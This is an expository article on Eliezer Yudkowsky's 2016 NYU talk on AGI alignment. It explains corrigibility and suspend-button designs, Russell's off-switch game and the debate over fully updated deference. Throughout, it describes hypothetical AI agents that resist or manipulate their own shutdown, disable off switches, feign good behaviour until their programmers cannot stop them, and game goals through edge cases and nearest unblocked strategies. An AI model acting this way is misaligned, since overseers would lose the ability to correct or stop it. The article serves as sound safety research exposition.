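# Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk on AI alignment at New York University's 2016 Ethics of Artificial Intelligence conference

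## The conference, the session and the ideas the talk relied on

On 15 October 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a talk at New York University (NYU) on how to make a very capable AI system pursue what its designers intend, a technical problem that people in the field call alignment. Yudkowsky had in mind artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI able to do across many fields what humans can do. Nobody had built one in 2016, and his concern did not depend on anyone being close. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, did not mean that he expected it soon.

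Yudkowsky, who never attended college, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He had co-founded MIRI, which relied on individual donations. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told Horgan that he introduced himself at parties as a "decision theorist", as a co-founder of MIRI, or by saying something about his fiction, depending on the party. Most of the concepts in the talk come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Yudkowsky also told Horgan that he cared about only one technological threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and that nobody had a graph of progress towards it. He thought good outcomes were possible but would take hard work that the main actors might have no immediate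 incentive to do.

MIRI's work was mostly mathematical. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, divided MIRI's agenda into highly reliable agent designs, designs that tolerate their makers' errors, and the specification of values. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), described a second agenda, on machine learning, and named two obstacles: writing down the right objective, and avoiding bad behaviour even where the objective does not quite match what the designer meant. MIRI was small. That autumn, in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished, it told supporters it had to raise another $160,000 within a month to go ahead with its plans for 2017.

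### The conference

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and the NYU Center for Bioethics hosted "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" on 14 and 15 October 2016. The philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers organized it with the bioethicist S. Matthew Liao. On the conference page, NYU's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organizers grouped problems by how far off they were. They listed privacy and bias in classification systems as current problems, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as upcoming ones, and the moral status of human-level systems as a long-term one.

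The organizers also listed questions for the speakers. In an earlier announcement, which a forum user copied in *[Link] NYU conference*, they asked how best to design "morally beneficial AI". On the later page, they changed this to AI "that aligns with human values", which is closer to MIRI's vocabulary.

The talks covered a wide range of topics. On Friday Peter Asaro spoke about killer robots, Kate Devlin about sex robots, and Adam Kolber about whether the code of a blockchain contract should always count as law. On Saturday afternoon Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discussed rights for AIs, and John Basl and Ronald Sandler proposed oversight committees to protect AIs as research subjects. A panel that included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman closed the event.

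NYU's final programme listed Yudkowsky's talk, "Difficulties of AGI Alignment", on Saturday morning, in a three-hour session called "Artificial Intelligence and Human Values", chaired by Chalmers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke first, on "Provably Beneficial AI", and Yudkowsky second. Meia Chita-Tegmark and Max Tegmark followed, then Wendell Wallach on machine ethics and Steve Petersen, who argued that a superintelligence might well turn out ethical. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made many of these worries familiar, had spoken on Friday morning, alongside Virginia Dignum and Yann LeCun.

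MIRI's page for the talk, Yudkowsky's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016), gives a different title and the date 14 October. The programme is better evidence for the date because it comes from the hosts and ties each session to a day, an hour and a room. Speakers can swap places after a programme is written, but MIRI's page directs viewers to a point 37 minutes into the video of "AI and Human Values", the Saturday session, which is about where a second speaker would begin. Most likely someone at MIRI wrote down the opening day of the conference. The two titles are harder to choose between, but the choice matters little.

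### The abstract

In his four-sentence printed abstract, Yudkowsky wrote that public discussion had concentrated on who will control AGI, and that this question is moot unless somebody solves alignment first. If no one can get the machine to do what its owner wants, owning it gives no control. He then promised reasons to expect the problem to be hard "even given an intuitively adequate choice of task for the AGI". This clause sets aside the philosophers' dispute about which values a machine should have. Yudkowsky claimed that the engineering would be difficult even if everyone agreed on a sensible task.

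Yudkowsky concluded that researchers should build up a lasting practice of technical proposals and technical criticism, and that arms races around AGI "should be avoided at almost any cost". The abstract gives no argument for the second conclusion, but an obvious one is that whoever spends the least time on safety has an advantage in a race, and if alignment is unsolved the winner gains nothing from coming first. In his Friday abstract, Bostrom observed that the technical challenges had recently begun to get some attention and turned to the political ones, whereas Yudkowsky thought the technical challenges still needed far more attention.

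He wrote a different abstract for MIRI's page, asking what could be hard about pointing a smarter-than-human agent at intended values or even at "simple tasks". The talk's worked examples come from these simple tasks.

### The Stanford lecture and the surviving records

Yudkowsky had given a longer version of the talk five months earlier, on 5 May 2016, in Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Distinguished Speaker series (Yudkowsky 2016, *The AI Alignment Problem*). In his introduction to the abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he called the New York talk "a shorter version". The four parts of the Stanford lecture cover why to describe agents by utility functions, three unsolved subproblems, reasons to expect alignment to be difficult, and the state of research. The subproblems are how to build an agent that changes little besides what its task requires, how to build one that lets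 people suspend it, and how to keep goals stable in an agent that rewrites its own code.

His reading lists for the two talks suggest some of what he cut. Both include work on the shutdown button, on the tendency of very different goals to lead to similar strategies, and on a fable about a machine that maximizes smiles. Only the Stanford list has entries for low-impact agents and for stable goals under self-modification. The New York list adds a few items, including "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should eventually do what humanity would mostly agree on wanting if people knew and thought as much as the AI did. He offered it as a target for "the second AI ever built", which suggests that he wanted the first one to have a more modest task.

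MIRI published a video, slides and a full transcript of the Stanford lecture. Its page for the New York talk links to the session video, slides and notes, but has no transcript. Wolfram, another speaker at the conference, posted both a video and a transcript of his own talk in *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*. *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog post from that December, embedded six videos from the conference, but it quoted a sentence from the printed abstract as if Yudkowsky had spoken it. Two journalists recorded some of what Yudkowsky said. Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, quoted a comparison with space probes and reported that he used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. Scientific American's *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?*, an eyewitness column, includes an unplanned joke about a wireless network.

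Nate Soares of MIRI credits "a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky" in his slide deck *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, without naming the occasion. The deck has the same title as the New York talk, and Soares warns, in nearly the same words as the printed abstract, that if alignment fails it does not matter which human stands closest to the AI. The deck is therefore a reasonable guide to the order and content of the New York argument, but it cannot show what Yudkowsky said there.

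### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Take a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She rates staying dry with her hands free at 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 8, and getting soaked at 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

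EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it scores 8 whatever the weather, so she takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 10 per cent, leaving it scores 9, so she leaves it. The scores represent only what she would choose, not amounts of money or pleasure.

Soares describes a machine in the same terms. It computes the expected utility of each available action and outputs the "sorta-argmax", the action with the highest expected utility or close to it, since no real machine can check every possibility.

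At Stanford, Yudkowsky explained why he would describe a future AI this way even though nobody knows how engineers will build it. He gave the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If she starts in Berkeley, she will pay for a ride to San Francisco, then another to San Jose, and a third back to Berkeley. If each ride costs $20, she ends up where she began, $60 poorer and ready to set off again. An agent that does not waste its resources in this way must have preferences that follow an order, without circles.

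A preference order is not yet a utility function, because it does not determine how the agent should weigh risks. Yudkowsky's further example, the Allais paradox, involves risk. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50 per cent chance of $1 million or a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which is the reverse of the first inequality.

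This inconsistency also costs money. The second pair of gambles is the first pair, played only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the chooser will pay a penny to move a switch from the safe game to the risky one. If the coin lands heads, she will pay another penny to move it back.

From such cases Yudkowsky concluded that agents advanced enough to have dropped these self-defeating habits "will behave as if" they had consistent utility functions. This let him discuss advanced agents without assuming any particular method of training them. Neither Soares's deck nor the New York reading list contains this argument, so Yudkowsky may well have left it out of the New York talk for lack of time. The talk still needs some such justification, since every example in it starts from a utility function.

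### Objections to the coherence argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a coherence argument, and it has met two quite different objections.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the first in 2018. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces it to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that an agent can maximize a utility function without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. The first premise sounds odd but is easy to verify. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, for any history of behaviour one can write a utility function that rates that history above all others. Yudkowsky's traveller is coherent if she enjoys riding round the Bay. Calling her foolish assumes that she cares where she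 ends up, and the mathematics does not supply that assumption.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own preferences. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility description exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it does not cover what happens to agents that violate those axioms.

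Thornley focused on the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this inability to rank two options a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming,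 and that it can reason backwards from them. The agent can therefore avoid such losses even though no utility function represents its preferences.

The proof shows that an absence of circular preferences does not imply that every outcome can be assigned a single number. It does not cover the traveller among the three cities, whose strict preferences run in a circle.

Defenders of coherence arguments have mostly replied by weakening their claims. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that the arguments permit any behaviour, but argued that they may still describe a pressure on agents against some of it. Soares, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, has the speaker on MIRI's side admit to using "you can't pump money out of it" as loose shorthand for a larger cluster of criteria. The same speaker still expects very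 powerful AI systems not to pass up free gains. Thornley's cautious agent does not pass them up either, so this reply does not answer his point.

A better defence starts from how engineers build AI. They generally train a system by scoring the results it brings about, and a system that runs in circles scores badly. Such training can supply the concern with outcomes that Shah found missing from the mathematics. This makes goal-directed machines likely, though not inevitable, and it is evidence about engineering practice, which no theorem about preferences can replace. The New York talk needs only this weaker claim. In Soares's version, the trouble starts with a utility function that the broom's maker writes down, not one that the broom acquires under pressure from clever traders.

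## Two worked cases in the talk, a cauldron and an off switch

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. In the slides that Soares adapted from Yudkowsky's talk, Mickey gives the broom a utility function that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This goal has two flaws, though it seems harmless because it concerns only one cauldron.

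The first is that the function leaves out nearly everything else that Mickey cares about. Mickey also scores a full cauldron at 1 and an empty one at 0, but he scores a flooded workshop at −10 and a death at −1,000,000, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and has many more preferences that nobody has written down. (MIRI's transcript of the Stanford lecture prints the scores for the flood and the death as positive. MIRI's slides for the same lecture have the minus signs, but score a death at −1,000.) The omissions would not matter if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, because both functions rank full above empty. They matter once the broom can do things that Mickey never considered.

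The second fault is that the broom has no stopping point. A broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full still gains by becoming 99.99 per cent sure. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares suggested that extra water might guard against a leak, or against a definition of "full" that requires water slightly above the brim.

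Suppose one more bucket brings that increase and carries a 1 per cent risk of flooding the workshop. The changes in expected utility are:

Broom: 0.9999 − 0.999 = +0.0009

Mickey: (0.9999 − 0.01 × 10) − 0.999 = −0.0991

The broom pours the bucket, and Mickey loses about a hundred times what the broom gains. The bucket is worth pouring by Mickey's own scores only if the chance of a flood is below about 1 in 11,000 and the chance of killing someone is below about 1 in a billion.

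Each fault makes the other worse. If the function contained all of Mickey's preferences, endless effort would be harmless, because the broom would add another bucket only when the benefit outweighed the risks. If the broom stopped at a good enough result, the missing preferences would seldom matter.

Soares's slides contrast the broom's goal with a "Task", a goal bounded in space, in time, in how fully it can be achieved and in how much effort it takes. The cauldron function isn't a Task, even though no outcome scores more than 1, because the broom maximizes its probability-weighted average score and can always push the probability of a full cauldron a little closer to 1. Soares would apply the same limits to the machine's internal subroutines, since a modest overall goal gives little protection if a subprocess, such as one that manages memory, is maximizing something without limit.

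Nobody knew how to write such limits down. At Stanford, Yudkowsky discussed penalizing the robot for its impact on the rest of the world. A penalty that counts the things an action affects stops working once the robot learns that every particle affects every other through gravity, because every action then gets the same penalty. He also considered measuring how far everything moves compared with a world in which the robot did nothing. A robot that cures a cancer patient would then have a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. Soares's slides contain none of this, so the New York audience may have heard only that bounded tasks are desirable.

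### Three attempts at a suspend button

When Mickey tries to switch off the runaway broom in the film, he ends up with many more brooms. Yudkowsky explained at Stanford that extra brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely, so even a broom without a survival instinct would have a reason to make them. It would also have a reason to stop Mickey from suspending it, since a suspended broom can't fill the cauldron. The off-switch problem is how to design an agent that people can suspend and that doesn't try to prevent or cause its own suspension.

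Yudkowsky went through three attempts at Stanford. Only the first is in the slides that Soares adapted from the New York talk, so the other two were probably not part of it. The mathematics comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Yudkowsky, a co-author, listed the paper on his page for the New York talk and credited Stuart Armstrong, another co-author, with studying the problem first. The paper's aim is a utility function that rewards shutting down when someone presses the button, and that gives the machine no reason to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents that the machine builds should also obey the button, and the machine should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

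In the first attempt, the broom scores 1 if the button is off and the cauldron is full, or if the button is on and the broom is suspended. Otherwise it scores 0. If the broom has a 0.9 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.99 chance of suspending itself safely, its expected score is 0.9 with the button off and 0.99 with it on, so it gains by getting someone to press the button. If suspension has only a 0.8 chance of success, the broom gains by keeping people away from the button. Soares's slides print the inequality for the first case correctly. The Stanford slides print it backwards, above a caption that fits only the correct version.

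The two scores need not match exactly if manipulating people lowers the broom's chance of filling the cauldron. Suppose suspension is worth 0.8, trying to fill the cauldron is worth 0.9, and people are as likely as not to press the button. The broom's expected score is 0.85. If a trick lowers its chance of filling the cauldron to 0.89 but cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, its expected score rises to 0.881. By the formula that Soares and colleagues derived, the trick stops raising the score once suspension is worth more than 0.8775. But the less a trick reduces the chance of filling the cauldron, the smaller the permissible gap, and a cleverer agent will presumably find ways to manipulate people that interfere less with its task.

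Soares pointed out at Google that even "suspended" is hard to define. A broom might meet the definition while a subprocess it had started kept filling the cauldron.

The second attempt makes the two cases exactly equal. It develops an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would simply take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent instead. In the Stanford version, the broom gets its normal score if the button is off. If the button is on, it gets its suspend score plus a correction, θ:

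θ = best expected normal score − best expected suspend score

If the broom has a 0.9 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.99 chance of suspending successfully, θ is −0.09. Suspension is then worth 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9, the same as filling the cauldron, so the broom gains nothing by influencing whether someone presses the switch.

If the suspend mechanism breaks, the best suspend score falls to 0, θ rises to 0.9, and the case with the button on is still worth 0.9. The broom loses nothing, so it has no reason to keep the mechanism working. If it could use the parts to raise its chance of filling the cauldron to 0.901, both cases would be worth 0.901 and it would take the mechanism apart. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, such an agent accepts any gain in its normal score, however small, and however much this damages its ability to shut down. It behaves exactly as if it believed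 nobody would ever press the button.

This failure depends on a detail that the Stanford formula leaves out. As printed there, θ is a single number, worked out before the broom has done anything. A broom with θ fixed at −0.09 would lose by breaking its suspend mechanism. But suppose the well runs low and the chance of filling the cauldron drops to 0.5. Suspension is still worth 0.9, and the broom again gains by getting someone to press the button. To keep the two cases equal, Soares and colleagues recalculate the correction for each first action that the agent might take:

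f(a) = E[normal score | button off, a] − E[suspend score | button on, a]

The recalculation keeps the agent indifferent, and it also pays the agent back for any damage to the button.

Soares and colleagues found another problem with the same formula. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the agent's button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays off only after heads, so the expected score with the button off is 10. The correction makes the case with the button on worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. They call this managing the news and thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix it. They saw less hope for the first problem, since compensating the agent for lost utility is central to the method.

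In the third attempt, the broom follows a policy that is optimal given the chance of a press that the policy itself produces. The broom treats that chance as fixed when it compares policies, so it gets no credit for changing it. Both the Stanford slides and the transcript pair the normal score with ON and the suspend score with OFF, which would have the broom fill the cauldron when someone presses the button. The slip was therefore in the slides before anyone transcribed the talk. With the labels the right way round, as in *Corrigibility*, the policy has to maximize:

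E[normal score | policy, OFF] × P(OFF) + E[suspend score | policy, ON] × P(ON)

Often no policy satisfies the condition. Suppose people always press the button on a broom that neglects its suspend mechanism and never press it on a careful broom. A careful broom would then score better by neglecting the mechanism, since no one will press the button, while a neglectful broom would score better by taking care, since someone certainly will. Neither policy is the best response to the chance of a press that it creates. Yudkowsky mentioned an amended version that does have solutions, but he called them odd.

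Soares and colleagues also rejected simply adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the machine would still search for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalties did not cover. They thought it unwise to run a program that conducts such a search, even if the search will probably fail. They also doubted that uncertainty would make a machine accept correction. A machine that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

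### Russell's alternative

Russell, who spoke just before Yudkowsky in New York, put uncertainty at the centre of his approach. He agreed that people could not count on switching off a machine that pursues a fixed goal. In slides for a colloquium at MIRI, he answered the suggestion of an off switch with the line "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". His solution was a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences but does not know at first what they are.

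*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, November 2016), which Russell co-authored, analyzes this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but does not know what the action is worth to the human. It can act at once and bypass the switch, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

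Suppose the action is worth +10 with a chance of 0.6 and −10 with a chance of 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision depends on information that the robot lacks. The robot would have no reason to protect a switch that lightning might trip, because a lightning strike doesn't depend on whether the action is good.

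This improves on the second suspend button, which at best left the broom indifferent, but the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the human less reliable. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which beats acting as long as the human errs less than 40 per cent of the time. If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9 − 10q, so the robot will bypass the switch if the human errs more than 1 per cent of the time. Bypassing human control is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that badly underestimates what it knows is of little use.

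Russell probably described this result in New York. His abstract in the programme, NYU (2016), refers to "some promising initial results" but not to an off switch. But he had already written in Scientific American that June that a robot unsure of human values benefits from being switched off. Three months after the conference, Russell (2017) presented both the game and the theorem in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*.

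### The dispute over deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged an important limit of their game, which is that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky and MIRI made this their main objection and called it "fully updated deference". In the example above, if the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5. A robot would get 6 if it disabled the switch, studied the human until it knew whether the action was good, and then acted only if it was. The robot has a reason to defer only as long as the human knows something that the robot cannot find out in another way.

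If the robot's conclusions are correct, this does little harm, since it refrains from the bad action without needing a switch. The danger is that its method of learning may be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a deliberately absurd machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) The machine is uncertain about human preferences, but only about the colour. Once it has asked and been told "red", it no longer needs the people who are trying to switch it off.

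Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell answered that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. With sensible starting probabilities, it would keep acting cautiously and asking permission. He also applied the theorem to the plan of resisting and observing, so the robot should announce that plan and wait unless it already knows how the human will respond. He added that if the robot's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 per cent of the available value, they would probably be much better off than without the robot.

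Yudkowsky replied that a machine can stop deferring while still uncertain, as long as it expects no further evidence worth collecting, and that if it can foresee that moment, it has a reason to protect itself now. He accepted that a rule for learning human preferences would be simpler to write than the preferences themselves. But he thought that every rule anyone could yet state would end up far from human values, and that a machine with the wrong rule would not let people correct it. Russell's 99.9 per cent does not answer this objection, because it measures how good the outcome is, and a small mistake in the rule can cause a large loss, as when the broom flooded the workshop even though its function was right about the cauldron.

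*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a study that MIRI supported, showed that Russell's condition is also easier to violate than the paperclip story suggests. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the formal framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still unsure what the human wants, but it takes the risky action whatever it believes and whatever the human tells it, even if the human tells it to shut down. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game can earn more than 2, so the human loses on average with any strategy.

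When Carey programmed the robot to obey shutdown instructions regardless of its calculations, the human could earn 0.9 per game. The loss returned once the robot could avoid the state in which the instruction applied. Carey argued that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the designers having specified everything else correctly. He recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify on its own, in a system with some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. The module could be simple to build, but Soares and colleagues had tried to produce those incentives with θ and failed.

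## Why Yudkowsky expected alignment to be hard

Without a reliable off switch, people can't count on correcting a machine's goal after it starts to go wrong, so the goal has to be right from the start. The rest of Yudkowsky's argument is about why it probably won't be.

### From what people want to what the machine does

In one diagram from the slides that Soares adapted from Yudkowsky's talk, a group of humans thinks up V, the values they intend the AI to have. Value learning, in which the machine works out from evidence what people want, should then turn V into U, the AI's actual goal. Finally, the AI picks a policy that scores well on U.

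Soares marks on this diagram where different people look for the danger. Journalists expect the machine to develop "natural" desires, such as a hunger for power, that make U differ from V. Political arguments are about which humans the diagram should start with. Early science fiction, with its laws of robotics, is about the choice of V. MIRI is concerned with everything after V. In MIRI's transcript of his Google talk, Soares divided that work into designing the value learning and ensuring that the machine's search for good actions serves the goal it has learned.

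Yudkowsky called the idea that an AI has natural desires a fiction. A program does what its code leads it to do, and if it rewrites that code, it does so because of the code it started with. A machine might still seek power, but only as a means to a goal its builders gave it, perhaps by mistake.

The diagram also shows why Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered who owned the AI. A new owner changes V, but this affects the machine's behaviour only if U follows V. If it doesn't, a kind owner and a cruel one both get a machine with a goal neither chose. Soares imagined being given a box that could find, for any mathematical function, an input that makes the output extremely large. He could use it to mine bitcoin or prove theorems. But he would not know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe, because he could not write down a function whose output was extremely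 large only for safe inputs.

This argument is convincing only if control fails completely. An owner who can partly control a machine has real power, so his character matters a good deal. Owners also decide how long to test a machine and whether to start it, which is why Yudkowsky could call ownership moot and still warn against arms races.

Soares argued that a machine wouldn't close the gap between V and U just by being clever enough to understand English. Understanding English would improve its picture of the world, which it would use to pursue whatever goal it already had. He also pointed out that a machine tends to correct its mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. If the broom thinks the well is on the left when it is on the right, it comes back without water, gets a low score and has a reason to revise its belief. If it has the wrong goal, it gets a high score by that goal and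 so has no reason to change it.

### The four propositions

Soares's slides list four propositions, and the argument depends on all of them. Orthogonality is the claim that engineers could in theory build an AI to pursue almost any objective. In MIRI's transcript of the Stanford lecture, Yudkowsky limited this to goals that a machine can evaluate and search for, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality would be false if great intelligence always brought good goals, and builders could then make a machine safe by making it smarter. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that his position involved rejecting moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who truly grasps what is right will be moved to do it. He made this point in a guest post for the blog EconLog, which he recommended to readers of his New York page.

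Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources. Yudkowsky compared it to travel, where the first step is a ride to the airport whether someone is going to Toronto or Tokyo. Similarly, the machine seeks power as a means to its goal, without coming to value power for its own sake. Without convergence, a machine with the wrong goal might be useless, but it would have no general reason to compete with people or resist them.

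The third proposition, capability gain, covers several claims that are easy to confuse. A machine needs a certain level of ability to realize that its programmers might edit its goal. It needs an advantage over humans to become too clever for them to switch off. People will be caught without warning only if the gain is rapid. Yudkowsky said at Stanford that most listeners found rapid gain the most controversial part, but that most of the disasters did not depend on it. A machine that takes thirty years to overtake its operators can still resist them afterward. Slow progress helps only if people use the warnings and time it gives them.

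Yudkowsky relied on physics to argue that an advantage over humans is possible. Signals in the brain travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, neurons fire about 100 times a second, and each operation uses some 500,000 times the physical minimum energy. These figures show that performance well above the human level is possible, but not how soon anyone will achieve it.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), whose challenge had prompted the EconLog post, accepted instrumental convergence but rejected rapid gain. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He asked for a premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerous. This is a fair complaint about orthogonality, which is only a claim about what is possible, but convergence provides much of the premise he wanted. As a reader named John pointed out in the comments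 on Caplan's reply, if most goals lead a machine to seize resources, people could easily build a dangerous one by accident. In the same comments, Yudkowsky committed himself to faster progress than his argument requires. He wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life went on as normal two years after an AI passed an unrestricted, hour-long Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

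The last proposition, alignment difficulty, is that at least one part of getting an AI to do something large and good is a deep technical problem. If this is false, the other three describe a danger that ordinary professional care would avoid, much as engineers avoid building bridges that fall down. The first three propositions give little reason to believe the fourth, which Yudkowsky supports with a fable, a statistical effect and some comparisons with engineering.

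### An AI built to produce smiles

Yudkowsky's page for the New York talk refers readers to a fuller version of "the smile maximizer fable", so he probably told it there, although Soares's slides leave it out. In the version he told at Stanford, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do so only by making people happy, and everyone is pleased. After an upgrade it thinks of injecting people with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and the AI seems to work well again. After the next upgrade it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. By now it also understands that its programmers would change its goal if they knew its plan, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. The final jump in ability can come from the AI improving its own code, or from Google buying the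 company and adding 100,000 processors.

Yudkowsky used this scenario to explain several types of failure and did not present it as the most likely outcome. One of these failures was edge instantiation, the tendency of the best solution to a stated problem to lie at a strange extreme. A machine with an amount of matter M can make M/m smiles if each smile uses an amount m. The number is largest when m is as small as possible, so the machine fills the galaxies with molecular smiley faces. In a description of the general pattern that Soares quoted at Google, Russell had said that if a goal depends on only some of the variables in a situation, maximizing it will often push the others to extreme values. The smile machine's goal does not specify the size of the face or whether it must belong to anyone.

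Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, traces the example to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training AIs to make humans smile. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's objection that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. This is a good answer to the molecular faces if the better recognition is part of the machine's goal and not just its knowledge. But it doesn't address the heroin, because a drugged person's smile is on a real human face.

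Thinking hard about a goal in advance is not much protection. Yudkowsky recalled Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later sat on the closing panel in New York, proposing that an AI should seek to compress the data in its environment, since science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better by encrypting long streams of data and then revealing the key to itself, so that a string that had looked random would compress to almost nothing. At Google, Soares cited a small real case from Bird and Layzell, who used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up a signal from the test equipment.

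A context disaster occurs when a machine behaves well during development and badly once it has more ability or more options. Yudkowsky compared testing to drawing balls from a barrel. The draws tell you statistically what else is in that barrel, but a smarter machine is like a different barrel. The Arbital page *Context disaster* adds that draws from one barrel can be informative about another if the two are similar. Tests of a weak AI therefore provide some evidence about a smarter one, and the dispute is about how much. They provide the least evidence in the later part of the fable, where the machine behaves well because it knows people are watching.

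The move from heroin to home-made opiates is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if a machine ranks option X highest and its designers add a penalty for X, the next-best option may be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky imagines telling the cauldron robot to move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The robot uses its 50 kilograms to build other robots, which flood the workshop. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering strategies, had already done something similar in a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to block one of its strategies, it found another close to it, according to a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*.

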